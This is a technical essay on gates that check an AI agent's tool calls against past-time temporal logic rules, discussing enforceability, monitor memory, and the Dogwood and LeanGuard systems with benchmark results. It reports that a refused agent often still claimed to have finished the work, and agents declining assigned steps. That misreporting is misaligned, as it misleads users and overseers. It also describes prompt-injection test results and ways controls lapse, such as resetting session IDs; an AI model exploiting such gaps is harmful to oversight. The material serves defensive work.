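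The case is also weaker in practice, because worst-case bounds are a poor guide to the size of actual automata. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, cite earlier findings that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. They also built minimal automata for a set of LTLf benchmark formulas and for the same formulas reversed. The theoretical limit for the reversed formulas is exponentially lower, yet their automata were often about as large as those for the originals, or larger. A reversed formula expresses a different property, so this does not compare two versions of one rule.

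### When the past-time form has a real advantage

For the shop's simplest rule, monitors for the future-time formula ¬delete W approve and the past-time formula delete → O approve each need one bit to record whether an approval has come.

A gate can also work without automata or progression. Brunello and colleagues show that a monitor can evaluate some formulas directly on the trace, in time proportional to the trace's length times the formula's length. This works for future-time safety formulas that Kupferman and Vardi call "intentionally safe", meaning that the events recorded so far are always enough to demonstrate a violation. The future-time versions of the shop's three rules qualify, because each violation is a forbidden call already in the trace.

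If the gate repeats this evaluation from the beginning for each call, the total work grows with the square of the trace length. For a session of 200 events and a formula of ten symbols, that is about 200,000 elementary steps, compared with about 2,000 for a monitor that stores its bits. Both are negligible beside the computation needed to run a language model 200 times, so speed is a weak reason to choose past-time operators for a single short session.

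The advantage matters more when many people or programs write the rules and nobody checks how much memory and computation each one needs. An administrator can count the temporal operators in a past-time rule to find the most memory its monitor will need. LTL in general has no such guarantee, since, as Roşu notes, a monitor that reads the trace only once can need exponential space. A future-time rule may also not be intentionally safe. The best known method for checking this in full LTL takes exponential space, while past-time rules on finite traces always pass. Storing bits also saves work when a gate runs continuously for months, because the gate never has to keep or reread the whole trace.

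A gate that checks a past-time rule can also keep working after a violation. Suppose a manager overrides the gate and deletes a record without an approval. The formula ¬delete W approve is then permanently false, so a gate that refuses calls whenever it is false would block every later call, even a search. The past-time condition delete → O approve is false at that deletion but true at the next search, and it permits deletions again after an approval.

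A future-time gate can behave the same way if somebody programs it to return to an earlier formula after an override. Past-time rules need no such programming, because each verdict concerns only the present call.

### Time windows

With time limits, true/false values are no longer enough, because the gate has to know how old an approval is. How much it must store depends on the limits:

- **An upper limit only.** For O[0,60] approve, the gate stores the time of the latest approval. An older approval can never be valid when the latest one has expired.
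- **A lower limit only.** For ¬notify S(30,∞) process, which detects an overdue notification, the monitor in Hublet and colleagues stores the time of the earliest processing since the last notification. If that one is not overdue, no later one is.
- **Both limits.** Suppose the shop wants a cooling-off period, so that an approval takes effect after ten minutes and expires after sixty. The condition is ¬revoke S[10,60] approve. A gate may now have to store several times, because a new approval is not yet valid and an old one may expire first.

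In the last case, the gate can discard an approval once a later one has also passed the ten-minute mark, since the later one will remain valid for longer. It has to store at most the latest approval in effect and all newer ones. A revocation clears the list. Memory use now depends on how many approvals can arrive within ten minutes as well as on the formula.

### Separate approvals for separate objects

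When a rule applies to each object separately, memory can grow with the number of objects. For the rule ∀r. (delete(r) → (¬revoke(r) S approve(r))), the single bit b becomes a set of record numbers. An approval adds the record's number to the set, and a revocation removes it. After approve(17), approve(42) and revoke(17), the set contains only 42.

The update equation is the same as before, applied to every record at once. MonPoly, a monitoring tool from Basin and colleagues, does this with tables of values instead of bits. It also outputs the values for which a rule fails, so a gate based on it could report to the agent which record lacks an approval.

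Under some rules, such as delete(r) → O approve(r), the set never shrinks, because the gate must store every record that anybody has ever approved. Basin and colleagues point out that monitoring such a condition can take memory proportional to the entire trace. No algorithm avoids this, because two different sets of approved records differ in at least one record, and the next call might try to delete that record.

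For one customer's session, the set will be tiny. For a gate that serves a whole company for a year, it could become large, and the choice of rule then affects how much the gate must store as well as what the rule means. A 60-minute limit lets the gate drop old approvals. In the procedure Basin and colleagues describe for this type of rule, the monitor stores pairs of a value and the time of its latest event. At each step it removes expired pairs, updates the time for any value that has occurred again, and then checks the present event. A single-use rule also keeps the set small if the agent uses most of its approvals.

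The objects themselves can be large. If a supervisor approves the exact text of an email, the gate has to store that text or something that identifies it. HashMon, a variant of MonPoly, can save memory by replacing long values with short, randomized hashes, which are codes computed from those values. However, two different texts can occasionally have the same hash, and the gate would then accept an email that nobody approved. Longer hashes make this less likely.

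### Changing a rule during a session

The stored bits take up little space because they leave out most of the trace. This becomes a problem if the shop changes its rule while an agent is mid-task, because the new rule may depend on events that the old rule ignored.

Suppose the shop replaces delete → O approve with the stricter delete → (¬revoke S approve). The old monitor's stored bit isn't enough to enforce the new rule. The bit is the same after "approve" and after "approve, revoke", since O approve is true in both cases, but the new rule permits a deletion after the first trace and forbids it after the second. Switching in the opposite direction also fails, because the bit for ¬revoke S approve is false after both "search" and "approve, revoke", while O approve is false after the first and true after the second.

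Hublet and colleagues study when such a change is possible from the stored state alone, for monitors that keep a separate state for each subformula, as most practical tools do. The policy can change if any two traces that leave the old monitor in equivalent states would also leave the new monitor in equivalent states. Shortening a notification deadline from 30 days to 15 passes this test, because the monitor has stored how long ago the system processed the data. Limits on the age of an approval are less flexible, since a gate that discards approvals after 60 minutes can switch to a limit of 30 minutes but not 90.

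Two formulas with the same meaning can differ in whether the rule can be changed later. Suppose either a supervisor or a team leader may approve a deletion, and the shop later decides to accept only supervisors. If the old condition was O supervisor ∨ O leader, the gate stores one bit for each and can keep using the supervisor's bit. If the old condition was O(supervisor ∨ leader), the gate stores a single bit for both, which doesn't record who gave the approval. Hublet and colleagues use the same pair of formulas, with P and Q, to show that whether a rule can be changed depends on how it was written. Deciding whether a change is possible is PSPACE-complete for pLTL, and far harder with time limits on a continuous clock.

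The simplest remedy is to keep the trace and run the new monitor over it from the beginning. Hublet and colleagues reject this for long-running systems because it requires a saved history and may take a long time. Both objections matter little for an agent session of a few hundred events. But replaying works only if the trace contains the information needed to check the new rule, so it can't check a rule about revocations if the shop never recorded them.

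Without a trace, the gate can set each unknown bit to the value that leads to refusal. For a rule that requires an approval, that value is "false", and the agent has to ask again. For "delete at most once", delete → ¬Y O delete, the value is "true", because "false" would mean that no deletion has happened yet, and the gate would permit a second one. Setting the bit to "true" blocks all further deletions in that session, including a legitimate first one.

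## What refusing a call can and cannot enforce

The gate can only refuse calls, which is enough to guarantee a precondition rule. It cannot make the agent do anything, and it doesn't stop the agent from taking permitted steps that leave it unable to finish the task.

### Why refusal is enough for a precondition rule

A gate guarantees "delete only after approval", G(delete → O approve), under four conditions:

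1. Whether a deletion breaks the rule depends only on the trace up to and including that deletion.
2. Every deletion reaches the gate before it runs, and the gate can stop it.
3. A refused deletion has no effect and does not enter the trace.
4. Events that the gate cannot stop, such as approvals and revocations, never break the rule.

The gate keeps every trace compliant, whatever calls the agent proposes. The proof is by induction on the events in a run. The empty trace complies because it contains no deletions. If the trace complies so far and the next event is not a deletion, the left side of the arrow is false, so the trace still complies. If the agent proposes a deletion and O approve is true, the gate permits it and the trace still complies. If O approve is false, the gate refuses the deletion and the trace does not change.

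The general version of this argument comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it just before it breaks a policy. Such a mechanism must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It can't use information about the future, so every beginning of an acceptable run must itself be acceptable, in case the program stops there. It must also reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that only safety properties meet all these conditions. A violation of a safety property shows in a finite trace and can't be repaired later.

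Refusing calls cannot enforce the rule "no confidential information may leak" because a single run does not show whether the rule was broken. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

The formula meets conditions 1 and 4, but whether every deletion reaches the gate depends on how the system is built. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. Similarly, an agent with command-line access may be able to delete a record without using the delete tool. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume a complete record of tool calls in *VIGIL*, a gate for agents that use third-party skills, and exclude whatever happens inside an opaque script.

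After a refusal, Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, while agent gates usually let the agent try something else. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026), which supports only prohibition and precondition rules, returns an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence it is based on. Schneider points out that some safety policies leave a program no acceptable way to continue after a refusal. Precondition rules don't have this problem, because they always allow calls they don't mention, such as a search.

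Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, restates the theorem for tool-using agents and treats a refused call as one with no external effect. The refusal may still change what the agent does next. Ray used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read, to test gates that use a language model as the judge. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

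A precondition rule holds however the agent reacts to a refusal, because the guarantee covers any sequence of proposed calls. But the agent's reaction can still cause harm that no rule covers, such as a false report to the user. In an experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a gate refused 86 attempts by a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to record a project step as done. In 70 of these cases, the agent's reply still read as if it had done the work. When the gate reported each refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

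### Events that a gate can record but not stop

A gate can't enforce every safety property, because some violations occur at events it can't prevent. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody should have to wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The violation occurs when the time runs out, which the gate can't prevent. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the mechanism can enforce it by halting the program.

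Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this distinction precise by dividing events into those that a mechanism can prevent and those that it can only observe. They compare two rules in which clock ticks are only observable:

- After a failed login, there must be no login for at least 3 time units.
- After a request, there must be a delivery within 3 time units.

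The first rule is enforceable because only a login can violate it, even though the mechanism cannot prevent failures or stop the clock. The second rule is not enforceable. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, so the mechanism has no grounds to intervene. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the mechanism cannot prevent that tick.

In the shop, suppose somebody proposes the rule "no revocation after the deletion", revoke → ¬O delete. This has the same form as the other rules, with a pure-past condition to the right of the arrow, but the supervisor produces the revocation and the gate can't refuse it. The gate could guarantee the rule only by refusing every deletion, including those that nobody would have revoked. A stricter rule always protects the original one, as Schneider notes, but it also forbids acceptable runs.

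A rule of the form "action → condition on the past" is enforceable if the gate can refuse the action. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is enforceable is harder. Basin and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and EXPSPACE-complete if the formula has time limits.

Refusing calls is enough to enforce time limits on approvals. Under delete → O[0,60] approve, the gate cannot stop an approval from expiring, but the expiry does not violate the rule. The gate will just refuse the next deletion.

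### A duty to act

Suppose the shop has the rule "after processing a customer's data, notify the customer", or G(process → F notify). The new event "process" occurs when the agent requests an operation on the data. A gate can only allow or refuse calls that the agent proposes. If the agent never proposes a message to the customer, the gate cannot cause one to be sent by refusing other calls.

The gate could prevent the duty from arising by refusing the processing instead, but this would also block agents that would have sent the message afterwards, because the trace at that point is the same whether or not the agent will send it. Ray uses this argument to prove that no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without interfering with compliant runs. A more powerful mechanism could hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then release both.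 This would often fail with a language model, which normally waits for the result of one call before proposing the next.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows this limit in practice. A simulated user requested a project's steps in a mixed-up order, with one cancellation, and the agent had to perform each eligible step exactly once. Using only the conversation, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of ten-step projects without error. That rose to 84% when software added an instruction about the requested step to each turn, and to 98% when a gate also refused wrong steps. The instructions therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

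Most of the errors that remained with the gate in place were omissions. The researchers traced 68 of them in ten sets of runs with this model. In 35 cases, the gate's record wrongly marked an eligible step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to perform, and in 16 it gave a wrong code or order number. Refusing more calls would not have corrected any of these errors.

**A precondition on finishing.** A gate can at least stop the agent from ending the run while it still owes a message:

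finish → ¬(¬notify S process)

The part in brackets is true if the agent has processed data and has sent no message since.

| Trace | Is the finish permitted? |
|---|---|
| search, finish | yes, because there was no processing |
| process, finish | no |
| process, notify, finish | yes |
| notify, process, finish | no, because the message came too early |
| process, process, notify, finish | yes, because one message covers both operations |

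A rule that the agent may finish only after sending a required message is an ordinary precondition, so refusing the call to finish is enough to enforce it. The refusal also gives the agent a chance to correct itself, because it comes while the agent can still send the message. VIGIL, by contrast, has a separate form for duties, which it checks when the run ends.

The new rule is weaker, however, than the duty. If the agent searches forever, crashes, runs out of budget or loses its connection, the customer gets no message, but the agent hasn't broken the rule. The rule also sets no time limit within the run, so a message sent after six months still satisfies it. Finally, the rule works only if the gate can refuse to let the agent finish. Many agents finish by requesting no more tools, so the host program has to treat this as a finish event and, if the gate refuses it, make the model continue.

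The shop could demand the message immediately. Let "call" be true whenever the agent requests anything, including finishing:

(call ∧ ¬notify) → ¬Y(¬notify S process)

A stricter rule allows the agent to do nothing after processing data except send the message. Schneider describes a similar policy, under which a seller who has received a payment may do nothing but provide the service. He observes that this still doesn't guarantee the service, because the seller can stop altogether. The stricter rule can also prevent the agent from sending the message. If the agent needs to look up the customer's email address first, the gate will refuse the search.

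**A deadline.** The other conversion keeps the time limit but gives up prevention. The earlier formula from Hublet and colleagues,

¬(¬notify S(30,∞) process)

becomes false when a notification is overdue. If the agent processes data on day 0 and sends no message, the daily clock event on day 31 breaks the rule, and the gate can't refuse it. A monitor can raise an alarm at that point, but the message is already late.

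An earlier limit on the agent's calls can apply some pressure before the deadline:

call → ¬(¬notify S(25,∞) process)

From day 26, the gate refuses every call except the overdue message, which passes because it makes the bracketed part false. This leaves the agent several days to comply, but it cannot do other work in those days. The rule still does not guarantee that the message is sent, because an agent that is idle all week proposes no calls for the gate to refuse.

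A real guarantee needs a component that can act. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) classifies events by whether an enforcer can observe, suppress or cause them. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) can insert a missing event just before it is due. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, describes enforcers that can issue commands at any time. The shop's software could likewise send a standard notification on day 30. This is probably the best solution when the text is fixed, but it doesn't help when the agent must use judgement to write the message, for example to explain what it changed and why.

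Some agent developers are also exploring ways to do more than refuse calls. MENTOR guides the agent towards completing its task, and AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood about what must eventually happen.

### Permitted steps into a dead end

Consider the rule "send an email only if no confidential file was ever read":

send → ¬O read

Here "read" means reading a confidential file. Schneider's first example of an enforceable policy is nearly the same, and rules like it substitute for the unenforceable policy "no confidential information may leak". The substitute is stricter because it also forbids emails unrelated to the file.

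Suppose a manager asks an agent to email the shop's opening hours to a customer and to summarize a confidential contract for the manager in the chat. If the agent sends the email first, it can do both. If it starts with the contract, the gate permits the reading, as it should under this rule, and then refuses the email. O read stays true for the rest of the session, so the gate will keep refusing the email, and the agent can't finish its task even though it has broken no rule.

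The rule is still easy to keep after the reading, because the agent can go on searching or reading indefinitely. A familiar refinement of safety therefore doesn't help. Roşu calls a safety property over finite traces "persistent" if every trace in it has a longer continuation that is also in it, and the email rule is persistent. Similarly, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) shows that a gate needs no look-ahead if every call that keeps the contract leaves a state from which the agent can go on keeping it. This condition ensures that the agent can keep the contract, but it protects the agent's ability to complete the task only if the contract includes the task.

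To avoid the dead end, the gate would have to refuse to let the agent read the contract while the email is outstanding. But a second manager may want only the summary, and then the gate should let the agent read the contract at once. If the trace contains only the agent's calls, it is the same in both sessions when the agent proposes to read the contract. Any past-time formula therefore has the same value in both, so the gate must be wrong in one of them.

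The shop could record the manager's request for an email as an event, "assigned", and add this rule:

read → ¬(¬send S assigned)

The gate now blocks reads of confidential files until the agent has sent the email. This works, and the rule is a past-time formula, but somebody had to foresee the problem to write the rule, because evaluating the formula involves no prediction.

Finding dead ends automatically requires a model of what can still happen. The model must include the steps the task needs, the calls the rules will permit and what other people may do. If it has finitely many states, a program can work backwards from those in which the task is complete. It marks these states, then keeps marking any state from which a permitted call leads to a marked one, until it finds no more. A call from a marked state to an unmarked one leads to a dead end. If the outcome also depends on a supervisor,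 who may refuse an approval, the program should mark a state only if the agent can finish the task whatever the supervisor decides.

*Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) studies this problem for business processes. In its example, task 1 is followed by either task 2 or task 3. One employee may perform all three tasks and another only task 1, but nobody may perform both task 1 and task 2. If the first employee performs task 1, nobody is left who may perform task 2. The solution is to refuse task 1 to the first employee, although no rule forbids it, and leave it to the second. Even with a complete model of the process, deciding whether such a solution exists is NP-hard. An agent's task is usually a request in ordinary language, for which nobody has written a model.

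Refusals can also prevent dead ends. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a gate raised task success on a benchmark by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. Those calls themselves broke a rule, so the gate could block them without looking ahead.

Turning a duty into a precondition can leave the agent unable to complete its task or stop. Suppose an agent processing a customer's data may finish only after it has sent a notification by email, and another rule blocks email once the agent has read a confidential file. If the agent reads such a file before sending the notification, it can't send the notification and so can't finish, even though each rule is reasonable alone.

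One remedy is to give somebody the power to lift the restriction. If "clear" means that a supervisor has checked the session and allows emails again, the rule can be

send → (¬read WS clear)

Weak "since" is the correct operator here because sending is permitted by default. After a reading, the agent must wait for clearance before sending, which is much better than a permanent refusal if someone is available to give clearance.

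Another option is to undo the agent's mistake. Li and colleagues let the host program respond to a violation by halting the run, asking the user or restoring an earlier checkpoint so that the agent can plan again. But restoring files doesn't remove the contract's text from the model's conversation. Unless the host restores the conversation too, the gate has to keep the event of reading the contract in its trace, so the email remains blocked.

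## Past-time operators in two agent policy languages, Dogwood and LeanGuard

Dogwood is the policy language of a commercial agent platform, and LeanGuard is a research system with published test results. Both let developers write precondition rules with past-time operators and enforce them at a gate.

### Dogwood and Cedar

AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, has a gateway between agents and their tools. Since March 2026, any customer has been able to attach policies that the gateway checks before each call (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers wrote these policies in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever makes the request) on a resource. The decision depends only on the current request, so Cedar alone cannot distinguish a deletion that was approved earlier from one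 that was not.

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds a "when temporal" clause for conditions on earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition on the event history, writes the result into a field of the request and then passes the request to Cedar for a decision. The field works like the flag for the shop's approvals.

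In Dogwood, "formerly within" is "once" with a time window, and "since within" is "since" with a window on the event that starts the condition. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval came in the past hour. The approval must be for the same stock and number of shares as the sale, and the approval tool must have returned "approved: true". In the notation for time windows and variables, this is roughly sell(x, n) → O[0,60] approved(x, n).

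The translation is only rough because a Dogwood permit is not exactly a logical implication. The gateway denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. If the share rule is the only permit for sales, its condition is a precondition for every sale. A second permit for sales would add another way for a sale to be allowed, rather than another requirement.

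This is easy to get wrong, as the example policies in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* show. A fictional private bank requires a recent market price before every trade, a cap of $60,000 per session and an advisor's approval for any trade over $25,000. The policies express each requirement as a separate permit for the same trading action, but the approval policy permits every trade under $25,000 outright. With all the policies installed, the agent could make a $15,000 trade without checking the price, and could repeat it past the cap. The bank needs one general permit for trades and a forbid for each requirement, such as "forbid a trade unless a price check finished in the last minute".

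Three of the policies are also wrong individually, at least as printed:

- The cap adds up amounts from price checks instead of trades.
- The rule that should tie a trade to a portfolio from an earlier lookup compares client profile numbers instead of portfolio numbers.
- The rule that should stop trades after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor permits them "unless" there was recent contact, so it permits trades only while the advisor is away. Changing "permit" to "forbid" would fix it.

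The walkthrough's tables of expected decisions include cases that would expose the second and third mistakes, such as a trade 20 minutes after the last contact, which the gateway should refuse. Developers could run these cases in AgentCore's log-only mode before enforcing a policy. The same tests are advisable for policies that a language model drafts, because a draft with "permit" in place of "forbid" looks as plausible as a correct one. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that converts written policies into Dogwood.

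### A single-use approval, step by step

For each tool, AgentCore can record three kinds of event:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| request | the gateway authorizes a call | the call's inputs |
| response | the tool finishes successfully | the inputs and outputs |
| error | the gateway refuses a call, or the tool fails | the inputs |

A refused call therefore enters the history only as an error and cannot pass for a completed payment in a later rule.

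AWS uses these events to make an approval good for one transfer. With the long names shortened, the policy is:

```
permit (transfer)
when temporal {
    !transfer::response since within 1h balance::response
};
```

A completed balance check plays the part of the approval. The condition holds if there was a balance check in the last hour and no transfer has finished since. The next table follows it through a session, leaving out the requests for balance checks:

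| Step | Event | Does the condition hold? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | balance check finishes | yes | |
| 1 | agent requests a transfer | yes | allow |
| 2 | transfer finishes | no | |
| 3 | agent requests a transfer | no | deny |
| 4 | balance check finishes | yes | |
| 5 | agent requests a transfer | yes | allow |

A separate permit has to allow balance checks. Without it, the gateway would deny them and record errors, and the agent could never make a transfer.

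The example needs some changes before it can serve as a template for real approvals. An agent can check a balance at any time, so it can renew its own approval. A real policy should match the response of an approval tool whose output comes from a person, like the "approved: true" in the share example. The example policy also accepts a balance check on any account as approval for a transfer to any other account. Its full version compares the resource of the two events, but the resource is the gateway, not the account, so the policy author has to compare account numbers separately.

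If the transfer tool returns an error, there is no response event and the approval remains usable. That is right if no money moved, but wrong if the tool moved the money and then timed out. LeanGuard instead treats an approval as used once the call is sent, whatever the outcome.

The bank walkthrough applies the same pattern to trades over $25,000, but any completed trade cancels the approval, even a small one that didn't need approval. If the advisor approves a $30,000 trade and the agent makes a $5,000 trade first, the approval policy no longer permits the larger trade.

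### The current request and calls in progress

A condition on the same action includes the current request, which is why the single-use policy matches responses. Counts also include the current request. AWS's rate limit forbids a transfer when there are more than three transfer requests in the last five minutes, including the current one, so the gateway allows three transfers and denies the fourth. An author who thought the count covered only earlier calls would write "three or more", and the gateway would then deny the third transfer.

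For totals, including the current request is an advantage. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. None of them has finished when the gateway checks the third:

| Transfer | Total over responses | Decision | Total over requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
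| third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

A total over responses misses every transfer that is still in progress, so the agent moves $6,000. A total over requests is safer because it includes those transfers. It also includes authorized transfers that later fail, so it can be stricter than the shop or bank intended.

Checking requests one at a time doesn't solve this. According to AWS's walkthrough, AgentCore already never processes more than one authorization request per session at once. This orders the decisions, but the gateway can still decide whether to allow a second transfer before the first has finished.

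The single-use policy also depends on responses and has the same gap. If it matched requests instead, each transfer would block itself. A partial fix is to add a forbid rule that applies when there has been more than one transfer request in the last minute. The gateway then refuses the second of two simultaneous transfers. However, this limits transfers to one per minute, and the gap remains for any transfer that takes longer than a minute.

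AWS advises developers to wait for a call's response before issuing a call that depends on it. The delay in recording responses can cause two kinds of error. If an approval's response arrives late, the gateway refuses a legitimate transfer, and the agent can try again. If a transfer's response arrives late, the gateway may allow a second transfer that nobody approved.

### Sessions, limits and lost history

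A temporal condition covers only events from the same session. The calling software chooses a session ID and sends it with every request. AgentCore combines this ID with the end user's identity, so two users with the same session ID still have separate histories. If a policy engine has temporal policies and a request has no session ID, the request fails.

AWS sets three limits:

- A policy engine, which is the set of policies attached to a gateway, can have at most 25 temporal policies.
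- Each temporal policy can have at most three temporal operators.
- A time window can be at most 24 hours long.

The operator limit is more than enough for common preconditions. A single-use or revocable approval needs one operator, even with a time limit. If an action has more than three prerequisites, a policy author can put each one in its own `forbid` rule.

The window limit has larger consequences because every condition needs a window, so Dogwood has no unlimited "once". Rules that require an earlier approval only become stricter, since the agent has to get a new approval after a day. But the limit weakens rules that forbid an action because of an earlier event. For example, if a rule forbids an agent to send email once it has read a confidential file, the ban lapses 24 hours after the reading, even if the file's text is still in the model's conversation.

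Starting a new session has the same effect immediately, because a new session has no history. AWS warns that a rate limit does not protect against a caller who controls the session ID, since the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. The same must be true of the email rule. Software that the agent cannot influence should therefore choose the session ID.

Adding or updating a temporal policy also erases the history, because AgentCore then invalidates all the engine's open sessions. The next request in one of those sessions fails with a conflict error, and the caller has to begin a new session. This avoids applying a new rule to a history that the gateway recorded for an old one. But with an empty history, a rule that requires an earlier approval still blocks the action, while a rule that bans an action after an earlier event does not. An administrator who changes an unrelated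 rule would therefore also lift the ban on email in every session that restarts.

### What Dogwood gives up

Cedar is attractive partly because software can analyse its policies. AWS argues that a gate only scales if people can reason about its policies more easily than about the agent's behaviour. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists decidable policy comparison among NVIDIA's reasons for using Cedar in OpenShell, its software for running agents in a restricted environment. "Decidable" means that a program can always determine, for example, whether a new policy permits anything that the old one forbade.

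Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A company that adds one temporal rule can no longer use those tools to analyse its whole set of policies.

Such analysis is still possible with past-time operators alone, because every pure-past formula over atomic propositions corresponds to a finite automaton, and a program can compare two finite automata. Dogwood's variables and sums make the analysis harder, because even first-order logic without temporal operators has no procedure that always determines whether a formula can be true. A version of Dogwood restricted to the simplest conditions could probably allow some of the analysis again. Raman also mentions a path to temporal policies as a reason to choose Cedar, so OpenShell will face the same trade-off.

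Evaluating a temporal condition in Dogwood may take longer as the event log grows, according to InfoQ, whereas a monitor for a propositional past-time rule does a fixed amount of work per event. AWS intends the interpreter it published in August for testing the language, not for production. Anyone who builds a production gate on Dogwood must supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate.

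AWS's tables list the decisions that its policies should produce, not measurements of how agents behave under those policies. LeanGuard is the best source for such measurements.

### LeanGuard's rules and its proof

Sankar and colleagues published LeanGuard in November 2026. Developers write its policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its past-time operators are PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. Each can have a time window and can be restricted to related events, such as those for one order. PREVIOUS is a direct counterpart of Y, which Dogwood's documented operators lack.

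Like Dogwood, LeanGuard has permits and forbids, but it also has "requirements". It allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds and no forbid applies. A requirement therefore serves as the implication in a precondition rule. If the bank wrote its price check, cap and approval as requirements, all three would apply to every trade, and adding a permit could not weaken them.

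LeanGuard is fail-closed, meaning it refuses a call if it cannot evaluate a relevant part of the policy. Suppose a shop forbids the cancellation of shipped orders and an order's status is missing. A program that treats missing data as "false" would treat the order as not shipped and permit the cancellation. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call. Distinguishing "error" from "false" matters especially for conditions with "not" and "or", where one false part can make the whole condition true.

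The researchers also proved that the program evaluates the operators correctly. To prove this, they needed an independent definition of the operators, which they took from LeanLTL, a library for linear temporal logic. The main step is to reverse the trace, so it runs from the newest event to the oldest. This turns PREVIOUS into "next", ONCE into "eventually" and SINCE into "until", as it does for any pure-past formula.

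Reversing the trace "approve, notify, delete" gives "delete, notify, approve", and the condition ¬revoke S approve becomes ¬revoke U approve, evaluated at the deletion. The condition holds because an approval appears later in the reversed trace, with no revocation before it. In LeanGuard's version, each position of the reversed trace holds all the remaining history, and the last position holds an empty history, so a condition can examine several events together.

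The theorem states that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the formula holds on the reversed trace. The researchers then extended the proof to the complete decision, with its permits, requirements, forbids and errors. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down individual calls.

This kind of proof protects against mistakes in the evaluator, such as Havelund and Roşu's misprinted equation for weak "since" or their program's failure to check the first event. It does not protect against a badly written rule, such as one with the two sides of SINCE swapped, which LeanGuard will evaluate exactly as written. The guarantee also depends on correct data about the shop's records and on every important call passing through the gate. The proof does not cover the step that turns a customer's words in a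 chat into a record of consent.

### Results on τ²-bench

The researchers tested LeanGuard on 278 tasks from *τ²-Bench*: 114 in retail, 50 in airline travel and 114 in telecom. To write 45 rules for the agents' 43 tools, they had a language model draft them from the benchmark's written policies, then corrected the drafts by hand. Five Qwen models attempted every task once without the guard, once with a guard that only reported that a call had not run, and once with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. A language model played the customer, and another model call stood in for the screen on which the customer confirms a change.

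Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. They made none with LeanGuard, but this follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it allows and the researchers counted violations using its own rules. Of the 33 calls, 17 broke a rule about earlier events, 14 broke a rule about the current state of the data, and 3 were calls the policy prohibits outright (one call falls into two groups). So preventing about half of these calls required knowing what had happened earlier.

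The true number is probably higher than 33. The researchers could not check after the fact whether a customer had consented, so they left out changes made without consent. The count also leaves out calls that only read data, such as an order lookup before authentication.

Two existing guards had little effect on these violations. ToolSafe uses a trained model to judge each call, and Progent checks calls against symbolic rules about tools and arguments. Forbidden changes occurred in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, and neither difference is statistically significant. Of the 41 forbidden calls that ran under Progent, 23 broke a rule about earlier events, as one would expect if Progent's rules mostly concern the current call.

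LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in its two sets of runs. The table sorts them by cause, and a call with several faults counts more than once:

| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | Does it concern earlier events? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked authority or consent | 572 | for 338 calls, which lacked the customer's confirmation |
| The call was invalid | 551 | no |
| An earlier event was missing or out of order | 411 | yes |
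| The policy ruled the action out | 313 | no |
| The data was in the wrong state | 157 | no |
| Technical fault | 72 | no |

Nearly all the invalid calls came from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's phone. A simple list of permitted tools would have blocked those calls.

The two rules that are stricter than the benchmark account for 164 of the 411 calls. One allows the agent to modify an order only one time, and the other is a telecom rule about the customer's identity. The remaining 247 calls broke the benchmark's own requirements on earlier events. Most of those requirements are simple uses of the operator "once".

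The researchers classify the missing confirmations under authority, but these also concern history, because a confirmation must come before the change. The 338 and the 411 may overlap, so LeanGuard stopped between 411 and 749 calls for reasons of history.

**The effect on task success.** Refusing calls can prevent the agent from finishing its work:

| Guard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
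| LeanGuard, refusal only | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

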